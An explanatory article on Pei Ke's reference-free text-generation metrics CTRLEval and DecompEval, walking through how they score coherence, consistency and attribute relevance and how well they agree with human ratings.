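# CTRLEval and DecompEval: Pei Ke's metrics for scoring generated text without reference answers

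## What it takes to score a text without a reference

CTRLEval and DecompEval are automatic metrics that give machine-written text numerical scores for quality. The computer scientist Pei Ke was first author of both papers, which came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2022 and 2023. Each metric uses a pre-trained language model, a neural network that has learned to predict words from a large body of text, without training it on human ratings. CTRLEval turns the evaluation into fill-in-the-blank tasks, and DecompEval turns it into yes/no questions. The practical motive is that human raters are slow and expensive, and a developer cannot call them back every time a system changes.

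In controlled text generation, a system might be given the opening "The new café" and told to continue it in a positive tone. "Delighted everyone at our table" and "was wonderful and the staff were friendly" would both work, as would thousands of others. A reference is a human-written or approved answer to compare the output with, and it can record only one of these continuations. Ke, Zhou and colleagues (2022) point out in *CTRLEval* that it is hard to collect enough good references for every combination of opening and tone, which is why most work on the task does without them.

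### Why the usual scores fall short

The oldest automatic metrics count shared words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of a text's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from summarization, mainly measures how much of the reference the text recovers. Suppose the reference is the sentence about the friendly staff. The continuation "was terrible and the staff were rude" has the wrong tone, but it shares five of its seven words and three of its six adjacent word pairs with the reference. "Delighted everyone at our table" shares none, so it scores much lower.

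Metrics based on word overlap agree poorly with human judgment even when references exist. *DecompEval* (Ke, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared metric scores with human ratings on 1,600 machine-written summaries, using a correlation on which 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, reached 0.17 for coherence and 0.33 for relevance. The difference is plausible, since shared words carry some information about whether a summary covers the right content but very little about whether its sentences fit together. BERTScore also needs a reference, but it compares words through a neural network's representations of them, so near-synonyms count as partial matches. It did better than ROUGE-1 on coherence (0.28) but worse on consistency with the source article (0.11, against 0.16).

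Perplexity does not. A language model gives each word w of a text a probability p based on the words before it, and for a text of N words

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

If a language model gave every word in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity would be 20. Lower values mean more predictable text. But perplexity is a single number, and its formula doesn't include the requested sentiment. In the CTRLEval experiments, perplexity under the early language model GPT correlated at 0.33 with people's ratings of coherence and at −0.05 with their ratings of whether the text had the requested sentiment.

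Low perplexity can also be a sign that a system writes generic text. In *Generating Informative Responses with Controlled Sentence Function*, Ke, Guan and colleagues (2018) built a chatbot that replies to Chinese social-media posts with a required sentence type: a question, a command or a statement. A rival system had the best perplexity, 46 against 56 for theirs, because it tended to produce generic replies, but it produced the required type only 48% of the time. Judges compared the two systems on grammar and fit to the required type. When they had a preference, they chose Ke's system in 75% to 93% of cases, depending on the type.

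A developer can instead train a model to do the scoring. Such a trained metric learns from human ratings, or from examples of good texts and deliberately spoiled ones, and on the kind of text that it learned from it usually beats everything else. UniEval, a strong trained metric from 2022, comes in one version for summaries and one for dialogue. The DecompEval experiments ran both versions on both kinds of text, and on short descriptions of restaurants and hotels that neither version had trained on. These are the average correlations with human ratings:

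| Version of UniEval | Summaries | Dialogue | Restaurants | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for summaries | 0.474 | 0.315 | 0.279 | 0.285 |
| Trained for dialogue | 0.305 | 0.577 | 0.243 | 0.244 |

The figures come from a paper promoting a competing metric, but the drops are large. Classifiers have a similar problem. For CTRLEval, Ke and colleagues trained one that labelled the sentiment of film reviews correctly 94% of the time, but its correlation with people's ratings of sentiment in generated texts was 0.29. Part of that gap may come from comparing a two-way classifier with graded ratings, rather than from unfamiliar text. The 2018 chatbot paper reported that its system produced the required sentence type 99.2% of the time, as measured by a classifier that matched human labels only 78% of the time. The same classifier had labelled the chatbot's training data, so the score would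 count some errors shared by the classifier and the chatbot as successes.

Both of Ke's metrics are untrained, meaning they use a pre-trained model as it is. This approach lacks the advantage a trained metric has on data similar to its training data, but it is meant to give steadier results on other data.

### What the builder has to decide

Perplexity is an untrained metric too, but it gives only one number. The hard part is getting several from an untrained model. The first step is to choose the dimensions, which are the qualities to score separately. For the café text, they might be whether the sentences belong together, whether they follow from the opening, and whether the tone is positive. The summaries above have human ratings for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and the dialogue set has ratings for naturalness, coherence, engagingness, groundedness and understandability.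 The same name can mean different things in different tasks. "Consistency" means agreement with the source article in summarization but agreement with the given opening in controlled generation, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

A language model only returns probabilities of words, so the designer of a metric has to find text whose probability rises with the quality being measured, such as a missing sentence, the word "good" after "It was", or the word "yes" after a question. One phrasing may make "good" more probable than "bad" whatever text precedes it, which is a reason to use several phrasings.

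A metric that uses several queries has to combine their answers. A plain average gives a minor sentence the same weight as a central one. Taking the minimum gives the whole text the score of its worst sentence, and a sum grows with the text's length.

Length has spoiled established metrics before. Distinct, a common measure of diversity, divides the number of different words in a set of texts by the total number of words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, a paper with Ke among its authors, showed that this penalizes long texts, which cannot help repeating words. To see the size of the effect, draw words at random, all equally likely, from a vocabulary of 30,522. The expected ratio is about 0.85 after 10,000 draws and 0.29 after 100,000, although the source of the words has not changed. Their correction divides the number of different words,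 N, by the number that such random drawing would produce on average:

corrected score = N / ( V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C] )

where V is the size of the vocabulary and C the total number of words. For the random texts the result stays near 1 at any length. Real words are not equally likely, though, and on Twitter data the corrected score still fell as texts grew longer.

### Checking a metric against people

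None of these choices is proven to work, so the builder has to test the metric. Several people rate each text in a set, one dimension at a time, and the builder averages their ratings. For CTRLEval, each text received five valid ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Every batch included one deliberately spoiled text, and Ke and colleagues discarded the work of raters who scored it above the others. The metric then scores the same texts, and the builder computes how closely its scores agree with the average ratings.

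Here are five continuations of "The new café", each with a positive-tone rating and a metric score, all invented. The last column is d², the squared difference between the two ranks.

| Continuation | Mean rating | Metric score | Rank (people) | Rank (metric) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delighted everyone at our table | 4.8 | 0.62 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| was wonderful and the staff were friendly | 4.6 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
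| serves decent coffee | 3.4 | 0.71 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| opened on Tuesday | 2.8 | 0.35 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| was terrible and the staff were rude | 1.2 | 0.40 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. With n texts and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6

Two other coefficients are common. Kendall's compares the order of each pair of texts. People and the metric put seven of the ten pairs in the same order and three in opposite orders, which gives (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Pearson's uses the scores themselves and measures how closely they fit a straight line, which gives 0.74 here. Since the same five texts yield 0.74, 0.6 or 0.4 depending on the coefficient, metrics can be meaningfully compared only on the same one. Five texts are also far too few to judge a metric. Of the 120 possible orderings of five items, 21 reach a Spearman correlation of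 0.6 or more, so a metric that ranked at random would do this well about one time in six.

All of this concerns single texts. A developer who wants to know which of several systems is better can average the ratings and the scores for each system and correlate the averages. This correlation can be very different from the one over single texts. Suppose that a text's rating is the quality of the system that wrote it plus a random amount particular to that text, and that the metric's score is the same system quality plus an unrelated random amount. If system quality has a variance of 1 and each random amount has a variance of 3, the expected correlation over single texts is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25. Averaging 100 texts per system divides the random variance by 100, which raises the correlation to 1/(1 + 0.03), or about 0.97. The metric would then rank the systems almost perfectly, even though its scores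 are useless for choosing the better of two drafts by the same system.

Another weakness of system-level figures is that they usually cover few systems. Liu and colleagues tested their corrected diversity score on ten dialogue systems. On DailyDialog, one of two datasets, the correction raised the Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 and the Pearson correlation from 0.67 to 0.70. One system, AdaLab, scored far ahead of the rest on both versions of the metric and also had the highest human rating. Recomputing the Pearson correlations from the published scores without AdaLab gives about 0.34 for the original metric and 0.40 for the corrected one. The correction still looks like an improvement, but much of the apparent agreement with human ratings comes from a single system.

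### Two kinds of training that a metric can exploit

Text infilling is a pre-training task in which a program hides part of a text and the model learns to generate that part from the rest. The hidden part serves as the answer, so nobody has to label the data. A model trained this way can also score an existing filler by assigning it a probability. For example, between "The new café was wonderful." and "We will be back next week.", the sentence "The staff were friendly." should be more probable than "Lima is the capital of Peru." An infilling model uses both neighbouring sentences to score the middle one, whereas a left-to-right model such as GPT would use only the first. PEGASUS, the model behind CTRLEval's main results, generates only the missing part, while BART generates the whole text again, which Ke and colleagues suspected makes it less suitable for scoring short spans.

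Instruction tuning comes after pre-training. *Learning Instructions with Unlabeled Data for Zero-Shot Cross-Task Generalization* (Gu, Ke and colleagues, 2022) describes it as further training on a large collection of tasks, each phrased as an instruction such as "Summarize the following article in brief:". It aims to produce a model that can follow instructions for tasks outside its training, and the early examples were FLAN and T0. Instruction tuning is limited by the supply of human-labelled examples, so Gu and colleagues made practice examples from plain text, for instance by treating an article's title as the summary of its body. Without any human-labelled examples, a model with 700 million parameters averaged 49.6% on nine unfamiliar classification tasks, compared with 45.0% for an untuned model with 11 billion parameters. Instruction tuning is useful for evaluation because "Is this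 a coherent response?" can be one more unfamiliar task. DecompEval puts such questions to FLAN-T5, a model instruction-tuned on about 1,800 tasks.

### Pei Ke

Ke earned a doctorate at Tsinghua under Xiaoyan Zhu and Minlie Huang and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher in the Conversational AI group, working with Huang, according to *Pei Ke*, a profile on Underline, a site for conference talks. More recently, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IF-CRITIC*, list Ke at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. Ke's earlier work shows the interests behind the two metrics. Evaluating the 2018 chatbot required perplexity, Distinct, a classifier and paid judges, because no single automatic score covered both the content of a reply and the control over its form. The diversity paper corrected one of those scores the same year CTRLEval appeared, and the instruction-tuning paper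 came some months later, before DecompEval.

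## Scoring by filling in blanks: CTRLEval

CTRLEval gives a text separate scores for coherence, for consistency with the given opening, and for attribute relevance, meaning how well the text matches the requested sentiment or topic. Each dimension has several pattern evaluators. A pattern evaluator is a single fill-in-the-blank task, made of an input with a mask, written [M], and the output expected in the mask's place. The infilling model's probability for that output determines the evaluator's score s, and the score for the dimension is a weighted sum,

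S = β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + βₙsₙ

with weights β that add up to 1.

### Coherence and consistency

For coherence, the method masks every sentence in turn. The text "The new café was wonderful. The staff were friendly. We will be back next week." yields three pattern evaluators. One of them has the input "The new café was wonderful. [M] We will be back next week." and the output "The staff were friendly." Its score is the log probability of restoring the missing sentence:

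sⱼ = log P(sentence j | all the other sentences)

These scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better. If a text has only one sentence, the model's input is only the mask, so the "coherence" score is just the probability of the sentence on its own.

The formula as written adds up the log probabilities of all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a sentence, which would penalize long sentences. The published scores only make sense as averages per token. Ke and colleagues report a coherence score of −1.45 for a text about an economics book, whose four sentences run from 11 to 28 words. If that score were a sum, the model would typically have assigned an entire sentence, word for word, a probability of about 0.23, which is implausibly high for a sentence but plausible for a single token.

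The weights favour sentences with rare words, on the theory that specific sentences matter more to the quality of a text. For each word w, the paper defines

rarity(w) = log(1 + |C|) / f

where |C| is the number of sentences in BookCorpus, a large collection of books, and f is the number of those sentences that contain w. A sentence takes the rarity of its rarest word, and dividing by the total over all sentences gives its weight.

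The logarithm is the same for every word, so it cancels, and the weight is proportional to 1/f. Suppose a text has two sentences, and their rarest words occur in 10 and 10,000 BookCorpus sentences. The weights are then 0.999 and 0.001. If the sentences score −4 and −1, the text gets −3.997, while a plain average would give −2.5. The usual rarity formula in text search puts the division inside the logarithm, as log(|C|/f), which makes the weights differ much less. With a corpus of ten million sentences, it would give weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and a score of −3. Under the printed formula, one unusual surname can make its sentence account for nearly all of a text's coherence score, and a word missing from BookCorpus causes division by zero.

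Consistency uses only two pattern evaluators. One takes "The new café [M]" as input and predicts the continuation, and the other predicts "The new café" from everything after it. Both use log probabilities and the same rarity weights. Since openings in the test were short and ordinary ("The book", "The painting"), the printed formula would usually put most of the weight on predicting the continuation.

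### Attribute relevance

For attribute relevance, CTRLEval adds a short prompt to the text, such as "It was [M].", and compares the words that could fill the blank. A verbalizer supplies one word for each label, for example "good" for Positive and "bad" for Negative. The score for Positive is the share of "good" in the probability of both words:

s = P(good) / (P(good) + P(bad))

The weight of a pattern evaluator depends on the total, w = P(good) + P(bad), divided by the sum of these totals over all the evaluators. The assumption is that a prompt suits a text if the label words come easily after it. Here is the calculation for the label Positive with two evaluators and invented probabilities:

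| Verbalizer | P(positive word) | P(negative word) | Score s | Total w | Weight β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good / bad | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.976 |
| great / terrible | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.024 |

The result is 0.976 × 0.25 + 0.024 × 0.5 = 0.256. Multiplying w by s gives back the probability of the positive word, so dividing the total probability of the positive words by the total probability of all the label words gives the same result, or 0.021/0.082 = 0.256.

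The shortcut also makes a weakness easier to see. A prompt gets a high total when the label words fit the blank, even if they would fit equally well after any text. If a prompt always gave "good" a probability of 0.3 and "bad" 0.1, it would score every text at 0.75 and outweigh both evaluators in the table. The published examples suggest a similar bias toward positive scores. In the instructions for their software, Ke and colleagues score the text "The book is about NLP. It depicts fancy models." at 0.89 for Positive, although it is close to neutral. A glowing book review in the paper gets 0.99. Scores like these may rank texts well enough, but 0.5 would be a poor cutoff for calling a text positive.

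Using many prompts is the main protection against a bad one. Ke and colleagues started with a few prompts that had worked in earlier research, then paraphrased them and varied the order of text and prompt. For sentiment, they combined 24 prompts with three pairs of words (good/bad, positive/negative, great/terrible), for a total of 72 pattern evaluators. For topics, they used 32 prompts and one set of words. Some of the paraphrases are odd English, such as "It was towards [M]."

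### Agreement with human ratings

No standard test set existed for controlled generation, so Ke and colleagues built one. The sentiment part combines 15 openings with two labels, and the topic part combines 20 openings with four labels (computers, politics, religion and science). Four systems from 2019 to 2021 (CTRL, PPLM, GeDi and CoCon) each generated three texts per combination, for a total of 360 sentiment texts and 960 topic texts. Five crowd workers rated each text, for $0.06 per batch of five texts. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.626 for sentiment and 0.622 for topic.

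CTRLEval used PEGASUS with 568 million parameters. Its competitors included perplexity, under both GPT and PEGASUS, and BARTScore, a 2021 metric by Weizhe Yuan, Graham Neubig and Pengfei Liu. BARTScore gives BART one text as input and measures how probable another text is as output. It can use references, but the comparison included only its reference-free part. There were also three trained metrics: classifiers trained for each dimension, UNION, which learns to tell human writing from spoiled copies, and BLEURT, which learns from human ratings. These are the Pearson correlations with human ratings:

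| Texts | Dimension | CTRLEval | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Coherence | 0.440 | 0.390 (perplexity, PEGASUS) |
| Sentiment | Consistency | 0.323 | 0.273 (perplexity, PEGASUS) |
| Sentiment | Attribute relevance | 0.286 | 0.221 (classifier) |
| Topic | Coherence | 0.240 | 0.164 (BARTScore with PEGASUS) |
| Topic | Consistency | 0.234 | 0.188 (perplexity, PEGASUS) |
| Topic | Attribute relevance | 0.519 | 0.362 (classifier) |

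CTRLEval came first in every row, but most of these correlations are low. Squaring a Pearson correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that a straight-line fit to the scores explains. That share is 27% for topic relevance, 19% for coherence on the sentiment texts and only 6% for coherence on the topic texts. Noise in the ratings explains little of this weakness. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single rater, the average of five raters has a reliability of about 5 × 0.62 / (1 + 4 × 0.62) = 0.89, and a perfect metric could reach a correlation of √0.89, or 0.94.

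Some of the leads are also small. On sentiment relevance, CTRLEval's margin over the classifier nearly disappears when measured by Spearman's coefficient (0.301 against 0.291). For coherence on the sentiment texts, its correlation of 0.44 over 360 texts has a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.52, which includes its closest competitor's 0.39. The uncertainty about the difference should be smaller than that interval suggests, because both metrics scored the same texts. BLEURT reached only 0.259 for coherence on the sentiment texts, even though Ke and colleagues trained it on as many newly rated texts as the test set contains, collected with the same instructions.

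The paper's individual examples are weak evidence. In one pair, CTRLEval rated the review of the economics book better than a review of a book on the American Revolution, as the raters did, whereas perplexity and BARTScore rated it slightly worse. The raters' average scores were 4.8 and 4.6, and with five raters, that gap amounts to one person scoring one review a point higher.

Ke and colleagues also tested whether the metric stays reliable when the texts change. They first grouped the topic texts by the system that wrote them and recomputed the correlations within each group. CTRLEval beat the other metrics on all four groups and varied less across them. They then sorted the topic texts into quarters by human coherence rating and drew four overlapping subsets, each tilted towards one quarter. Each subset included every text from that quarter, while texts from a neighbouring quarter were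 included with probability 1/2 and those further away with probability 1/3 or 1/4. CTRLEval again had the highest and steadiest correlations, but this test is gentle because about 12% of the subset tilted towards the worst texts still comes from the best quarter. Neither test included a generator from outside the original four.

### Which parts matter

To find out what each part of the design contributes, Ke and colleagues replaced the weights with simpler rules and the fill-in-the-blank patterns with those of other metrics. The figures are Pearson correlations on the topic texts:

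| Version | Coherence | Consistency | Attribute relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CTRLEval | 0.240 | 0.234 | 0.519 |
| Plain average of the evaluators | 0.230 | 0.193 | 0.509 |
| Highest evaluator score | 0.232 | 0.177 | 0.517 |
| Lowest evaluator score | 0.152 | 0.156 | 0.415 |
| Patterns from GPT perplexity | 0.204 | 0.217 | 0.438 |
| Patterns from BARTScore | 0.124 | 0.184 | 0.397 |

The weights make a substantial difference only for consistency. For coherence, weighting by rarity raises the correlation by 0.01 over a plain average. Using the lowest score lowers the correlation for every aspect, so the least predictable sentence is a poor guide to how people rate the whole text. The patterns matter more than the weights. With BARTScore's patterns, which have no mask, the same model loses about half of its correlation for coherence and almost a quarter for attribute relevance. This fits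 with PEGASUS's pre-training, in which it learned to generate masked sentences.

Using more pattern evaluators also helped. Ke and colleagues drew 20 random subsets of each size from the 32 topic evaluators. As the subsets grew, the average correlation kept rising and the spread between draws shrank. With only a few prompts, the result therefore depends a good deal on which ones the developer wrote.

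The choice of model mattered less, except among the smallest models. On the sentiment texts, T5 with 770 million parameters came close to PEGASUS in all three dimensions, and BART was slightly better on coherence but clearly worse on consistency. Increasing T5 from 60 million to 220 million parameters raised the Kendall correlation for coherence from 0.239 to 0.285, and increasing it further to 770 million added less than 0.01.

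### Summaries, dialogue and new attributes

A year later, Ke and colleagues used CTRLEval as a competitor in the DecompEval experiments, on kinds of text for which they had not designed it. The Spearman correlations with human ratings were mostly unimpressive:

| Texts | Dimension | CTRLEval | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Coherence | 0.217 | 0.322 |
| News summaries | Consistency | 0.301 | 0.311 |
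| News summaries | Fluency | 0.132 | 0.248 |
| News summaries | Relevance | 0.196 | 0.264 |
| Dialogue | Naturalness | 0.254 | 0.266 |
| Dialogue | Coherence | 0.313 | 0.225 |
| Dialogue | Engagingness | 0.412 | 0.406 |
| Dialogue | Groundedness | 0.251 | 0.205 |
| Restaurants | Naturalness | 0.195 | 0.200 |
| Restaurants | Informativeness | 0.177 | 0.164 |
| Hotels | Naturalness | 0.121 | 0.165 |
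| Hotels | Informativeness | 0.158 | 0.158 |

On news summaries, CTRLEval did worse than BARTScore in all four dimensions. It wasn't built to score fluency, but it was built to score coherence, and the gap there was wide. One possible reason is that a summary packs separate facts into a few sentences, so even a good sentence is hard to guess from its neighbours. For relevance, CTRLEval was well behind even ROUGE-1 (0.33). It did better on dialogue, beating BARTScore on three of the four dimensions by Spearman's coefficient and on all four by Pearson's, though some of the leads were tiny.

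These numbers aren't directly comparable with the Pearson correlations from 2022, so they don't show that CTRLEval works half as well on summaries. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined 12 ways of computing correlation with human ratings, using 32 metrics and six datasets. They found that how metrics compare depends on both how the texts are grouped and which correlation coefficient is used.

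Attribute relevance is also limited in practice because every new attribute needs new prompts and label words. "Positive" translates easily into "good", but many attributes have no such obvious word. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) tested CTRLEval on chatbot replies with a required emotion, dialogue act (what the reply does, such as asking a question) or persona. The Pearson correlation with human ratings was 0.693 for emotion, 0.406 for persona and 0.123 for dialogue act. The paper's own metric, which learns its prompts from data, scored 0.682, 0.579 and 0.545. The researchers had an interest in beating CTRLEval, but the pattern is believable because emotions have names that fit naturally into a sentence about the text, while most dialogue acts don't.

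CTRLEval has some independent support as a metric for controlled generation, the task it was designed to evaluate. In *NLG Evaluation Metrics Beyond Correlation Analysis*, Nimah, Fang and colleagues (2023) found that the trained metric UniEval was not necessarily better than CTRLEval, or even than BLEU, for this task.

Recent work on controlled generation still relies on older tools. *C³TG* (2025) measures fluency with perplexity and asks people to rate attribute relevance from 1 to 5. *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation* (2026) uses trained classifiers and checks them against a large language model given a simple classification prompt. The two sets of scores had Pearson correlations of 0.915 to 0.955. These correlations are between two automatic methods, so they don't show how well either agrees with people.

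### Likely text and good text

CTRLEval, BARTScore and perplexity all start from the probability that a language model gives to some text, which is not the same as the text's quality. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that this is a problem for reference-free metrics in general. A text generator needs a way to score possible outputs for a given input, and a reference-free metric provides one. The highest-scoring output is therefore the one the metric's own model would produce if used as a generator, and a better text that differs from it scores lower.

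Their clearest example involves Prism-src, which scores a translation by its average log probability under a translation model. The German word "Kater" means both "tomcat" and "hangover". For a sentence about a man with a bad hangover, the correct human translation scored −1.6, while a translation in which he has "only one powerful cat" scored −0.4. Deutsch and colleagues found the wrong translation by searching for the output with the best score. The bias also appeared without such a search in German-to-English translation, where all but one of the competing systems scored higher than the human translations.

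It is less clear how much this harms ordinary comparisons. Deutsch and colleagues judged their optimized outputs with reference-based metrics because new human ratings would have cost too much. Agrawal and colleagues had earlier found no evidence that Prism-src ranked systems too high because they resembled its own model. Deutsch and colleagues recommend using reference-free scores to diagnose a system's behaviour, and never as a target to maximize. They accept that a reference has no obvious use for some qualities, such as fluency.

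Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, found a related problem in trained metrics when they compared several with crude measures such as length, perplexity and the amount of copying. DAE, a metric for whether a summary is faithful to its source article, had a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings but 0.76 with the average length of the passages copied from the article. Copying is a decent sign of faithfulness unless all the systems being compared copy little. Among faithful systems that wrote mostly in their own words, DAE ranked only 38% of pairs correctly, which is worse than chance. On one dialogue dataset, a simple combination of perplexity and length beat every trained metric they tried.

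Neither paper tested CTRLEval, and some of its dimensions are more exposed to the problem than others. Attribute relevance is the least exposed because its score compares "good" with "bad" after the same text, so a bland, predictable text doesn't benefit directly from being predictable. A bias toward one of the label words can still affect the score. Using several prompts and word pairs can reduce that bias but not remove it.

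The coherence score is more vulnerable to stock phrases and repetition. Masking should still penalize a sentence on an unrelated subject, but the score never subtracts the probability that the sentence would have without any context. Suppose that "We had a great time." has an average log probability of −2.0 in its context and −2.2 alone, while "The barista remembered our order from Tuesday." has −3.5 and −5.0. Context raises the second sentence's log probability by 1.5 and the first's by only 0.2, yet the first gets the better score. Rarity weighting doesn't fix this, because the weights always add up to 1. A text made only of stock phrases keeps its high score, and adding the sentence about the barista would lower it, especially since "barista" is rare. Repetition should also raise the score, since a model can easily restore a sentence that appears elsewhere in the text.

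The 2022 experiments give a rough idea of how much CTRLEval adds to plain predictability. For coherence on the sentiment texts, perplexity under the same PEGASUS model reached 0.390 and CTRLEval reached 0.440, so most of CTRLEval's agreement with human ratings was available without masking any sentences. The difference was larger on the topic texts, where perplexity reached 0.142 and CTRLEval 0.240. Ke and colleagues did not compare CTRLEval with text length, the other check that Durmus and colleagues' results would suggest.

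## Scoring by yes/no questions: DecompEval

DecompEval asks an instruction-tuned model whether a text has a certain quality and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no", rather than measuring how predictable the text is. This resembles CTRLEval's score for attribute relevance, but DecompEval can also ask about qualities that have no obvious label word. Before the main question, it asks a subquestion about each sentence. Ke and colleagues hoped that the subquestions would make the score more accurate and explain it.

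### From question to score

The prompt starts with the instruction "Answer the following yes/no question." After it come the texts that the dimension requires, with labels such as "dialogue history:" and "response:". For coherence in dialogue, the main question is "Is this a coherent response given the dialogue history?" A subquestion has nearly the same wording, with one sentence of the response inserted. A response with n sentences takes n + 1 steps:

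1. The model receives the instruction, the texts and the subquestion about the first sentence. The answer is "yes" if P(yes) is greater than P(no), and "no" otherwise.
2. The method appends this answer to the prompt, adds the subquestion about the next sentence, and continues to the last one.
3. The main question goes at the end, after all the subquestions and answers, and the score is

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

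In one of the paper's examples, two people are chatting about Washington, and one mentions a crab feast at a stadium with 100 gallons of crab soup. The generated reply says "Wow that's a lot of soup," asks whether the other person means the Fort-Reno Concert, and names someone who will perform there. The model answered yes, no and yes to the three subquestions, and the final coherence score was 0.855. To use invented numbers, probabilities of 0.59 for "yes" and 0.10 for "no" would give this score, since 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.10) = 0.855. The formula ignores the remaining 0.31, which would belong to other words.

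Human raters gave the reply an average of 2.667 on a scale from 1 to 3. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that is 0.833, which is close to DecompEval's score, but one example is weak evidence. The third answer is also odd because the last sentence is about the same concert as the second, so if the concert is off topic, both sentences should be.

The answers affect the score only as extra text in the prompt, so the score is not the share of "yes" answers, which would be 0.667. That text contains no probabilities, so a "yes" that was barely more likely than "no" looks the same as a near-certain one. A wrong answer about the first sentence also stays in every later prompt.

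### Where the procedure changes

DecompEval is untrained, but some of its scores require a reference. It scores a summary's relevance by giving the model a reference summary instead of the source article and asking whether the summary is relevant to that reference. It also needs a reference to score informativeness, one of the dimensions for short descriptions of restaurants and hotels. In another of the paper's examples, a summary about a disgraced chiropractor mentions his perfect patient-satisfaction rating, which the reference omits, and the model answered "no" for that sentence.

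Not every score comes from the final question. For the fluency and consistency of summaries, DecompEval averages the sentence scores, and for the engagingness of a reply it adds them up. Ke and colleagues took these rules from the trained metric UniEval to keep the comparison fair. Adding the scores favours long replies, because four dull sentences at 0.5 each get 2.0, while two lively ones at 0.9 each get 1.8.

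### Results on four datasets

Ke and colleagues tested the method with FLAN-T5-XL, which has 3 billion parameters, on four sets of rated texts. SummEval has 1,600 news summaries. Topical-Chat has 360 replies from chatbots that received a fact to use in the conversation. SFRES has 1,181 descriptions of San Francisco restaurants, and SFHOT has 875 of hotels there. Systems generated both sets of descriptions from structured data.

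UniEval is the natural comparison because it uses the same kind of question and the same formula. Zhong, Liu and colleagues built it by training T5-large in two stages (*Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, 2022). The first stage used about 186,000 yes/no questions from related tasks, such as judging whether one statement follows from another. The second used 30,000 examples per dimension, half of them good texts and half spoiled ones. To spoil coherence, for example, they replaced a sentence of a reference summary with one from a similar summary. Neither stage used human ratings of generated texts.

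The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings. The UniEval column shows results for the version trained for the same kind of text, except for restaurants and hotels, where it shows results for the version trained for summaries.

| Texts | Dimension | DecompEval | Best other untrained metric | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Coherence | 0.341 | 0.322 | 0.575 |
| Summaries | Consistency | 0.455 | 0.311 | 0.446 |
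| Summaries | Fluency | 0.285 | 0.248 | 0.449 |
| Summaries | Relevance | 0.355 | 0.326 | 0.426 |
| Dialogue | Naturalness | 0.435 | 0.266 | 0.514 |
| Dialogue | Coherence | 0.435 | 0.313 | 0.613 |
| Dialogue | Engagingness | 0.467 | 0.439 | 0.605 |
| Dialogue | Groundedness | 0.659 | 0.391 | 0.575 |
| Restaurants | Naturalness | 0.345 | 0.219 | 0.333 |
| Restaurants | Informativeness | 0.242 | 0.177 | 0.225 |
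| Hotels | Naturalness | 0.316 | 0.242 | 0.320 |
| Hotels | Informativeness | 0.302 | 0.172 | 0.249 |

DecompEval beat every other untrained metric on all twelve rows, though its lead in summary coherence is slight. UniEval averaged higher on the data it was built for, with 0.474 against DecompEval's 0.359 for summaries and 0.577 against 0.499 for dialogue. On other data, DecompEval did better. It averaged 0.293 on restaurants and 0.309 on hotels, slightly ahead of the better UniEval version, and it beat the summary version of UniEval on dialogue and the dialogue version on summaries.

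DecompEval's best results are for consistency and groundedness, which both concern agreement with a given text. However, the consistency score is an average over sentences, so it is not evidence for combining the answers with a final question. FLAN-T5 had already trained on the task, because its instruction tuning included the news dataset behind SummEval, but the tuning did not include the generated summaries with their human ratings.

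### How much the subquestions add

Ke and colleagues removed or moved parts of the prompt and also tried smaller models. These are Spearman correlations on Topical-Chat:

| Version | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 3 billion parameters | 0.435 | 0.435 | 0.467 | 0.659 |
| Without subquestions and answers | 0.411 | 0.399 | 0.433 | 0.643 |
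| Without the instruction | 0.427 | 0.418 | 0.442 | 0.651 |
| Main question before the texts | 0.431 | 0.402 | 0.461 | 0.601 |
| Full method, 780 million parameters | 0.217 | 0.165 | 0.390 | 0.525 |
| Full method, 250 million parameters | 0.175 | 0.206 | 0.386 | 0.291 |

Removing the subquestions lowers the correlation by 0.016 to 0.036. With 360 replies, a correlation of 0.435 has a standard error of about 0.04, so drops of this size are hard to tell from noise, although all four correlations fell. For groundedness, the position of the main question matters more than the subquestions. Without the main question, the method did not work acceptably. Most of the performance therefore comes from a capable model and a direct question.

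Some of DecompEval's advantage over UniEval also comes from its larger model. With the 780-million-parameter FLAN-T5, which is about the size of UniEval's T5-large, DecompEval averages 0.324 on dialogue, barely above the 0.315 of the summary-trained UniEval. A UniEval with 3 billion parameters might have transferred better too, but neither paper tested one.

A question's wording seems to matter less than one might expect. For each dimension of Topical-Chat, Ke and colleagues compared seven versions of the question, changing the auxiliary verb, substituting synonyms or reordering words, and found stable correlations. One version included the unidiomatic phrase "a natural body to the dialogue history". But all seven versions were meant to have the same meaning, so the test doesn't cover the harder choice of what to ask.

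That choice matters for groundedness, for example. Topical-Chat's raters judged whether a reply uses the given fact, but DecompEval's question is whether the reply is "consistent with knowledge in the fact". A reply such as "That is true" is consistent with almost any fact without using it.

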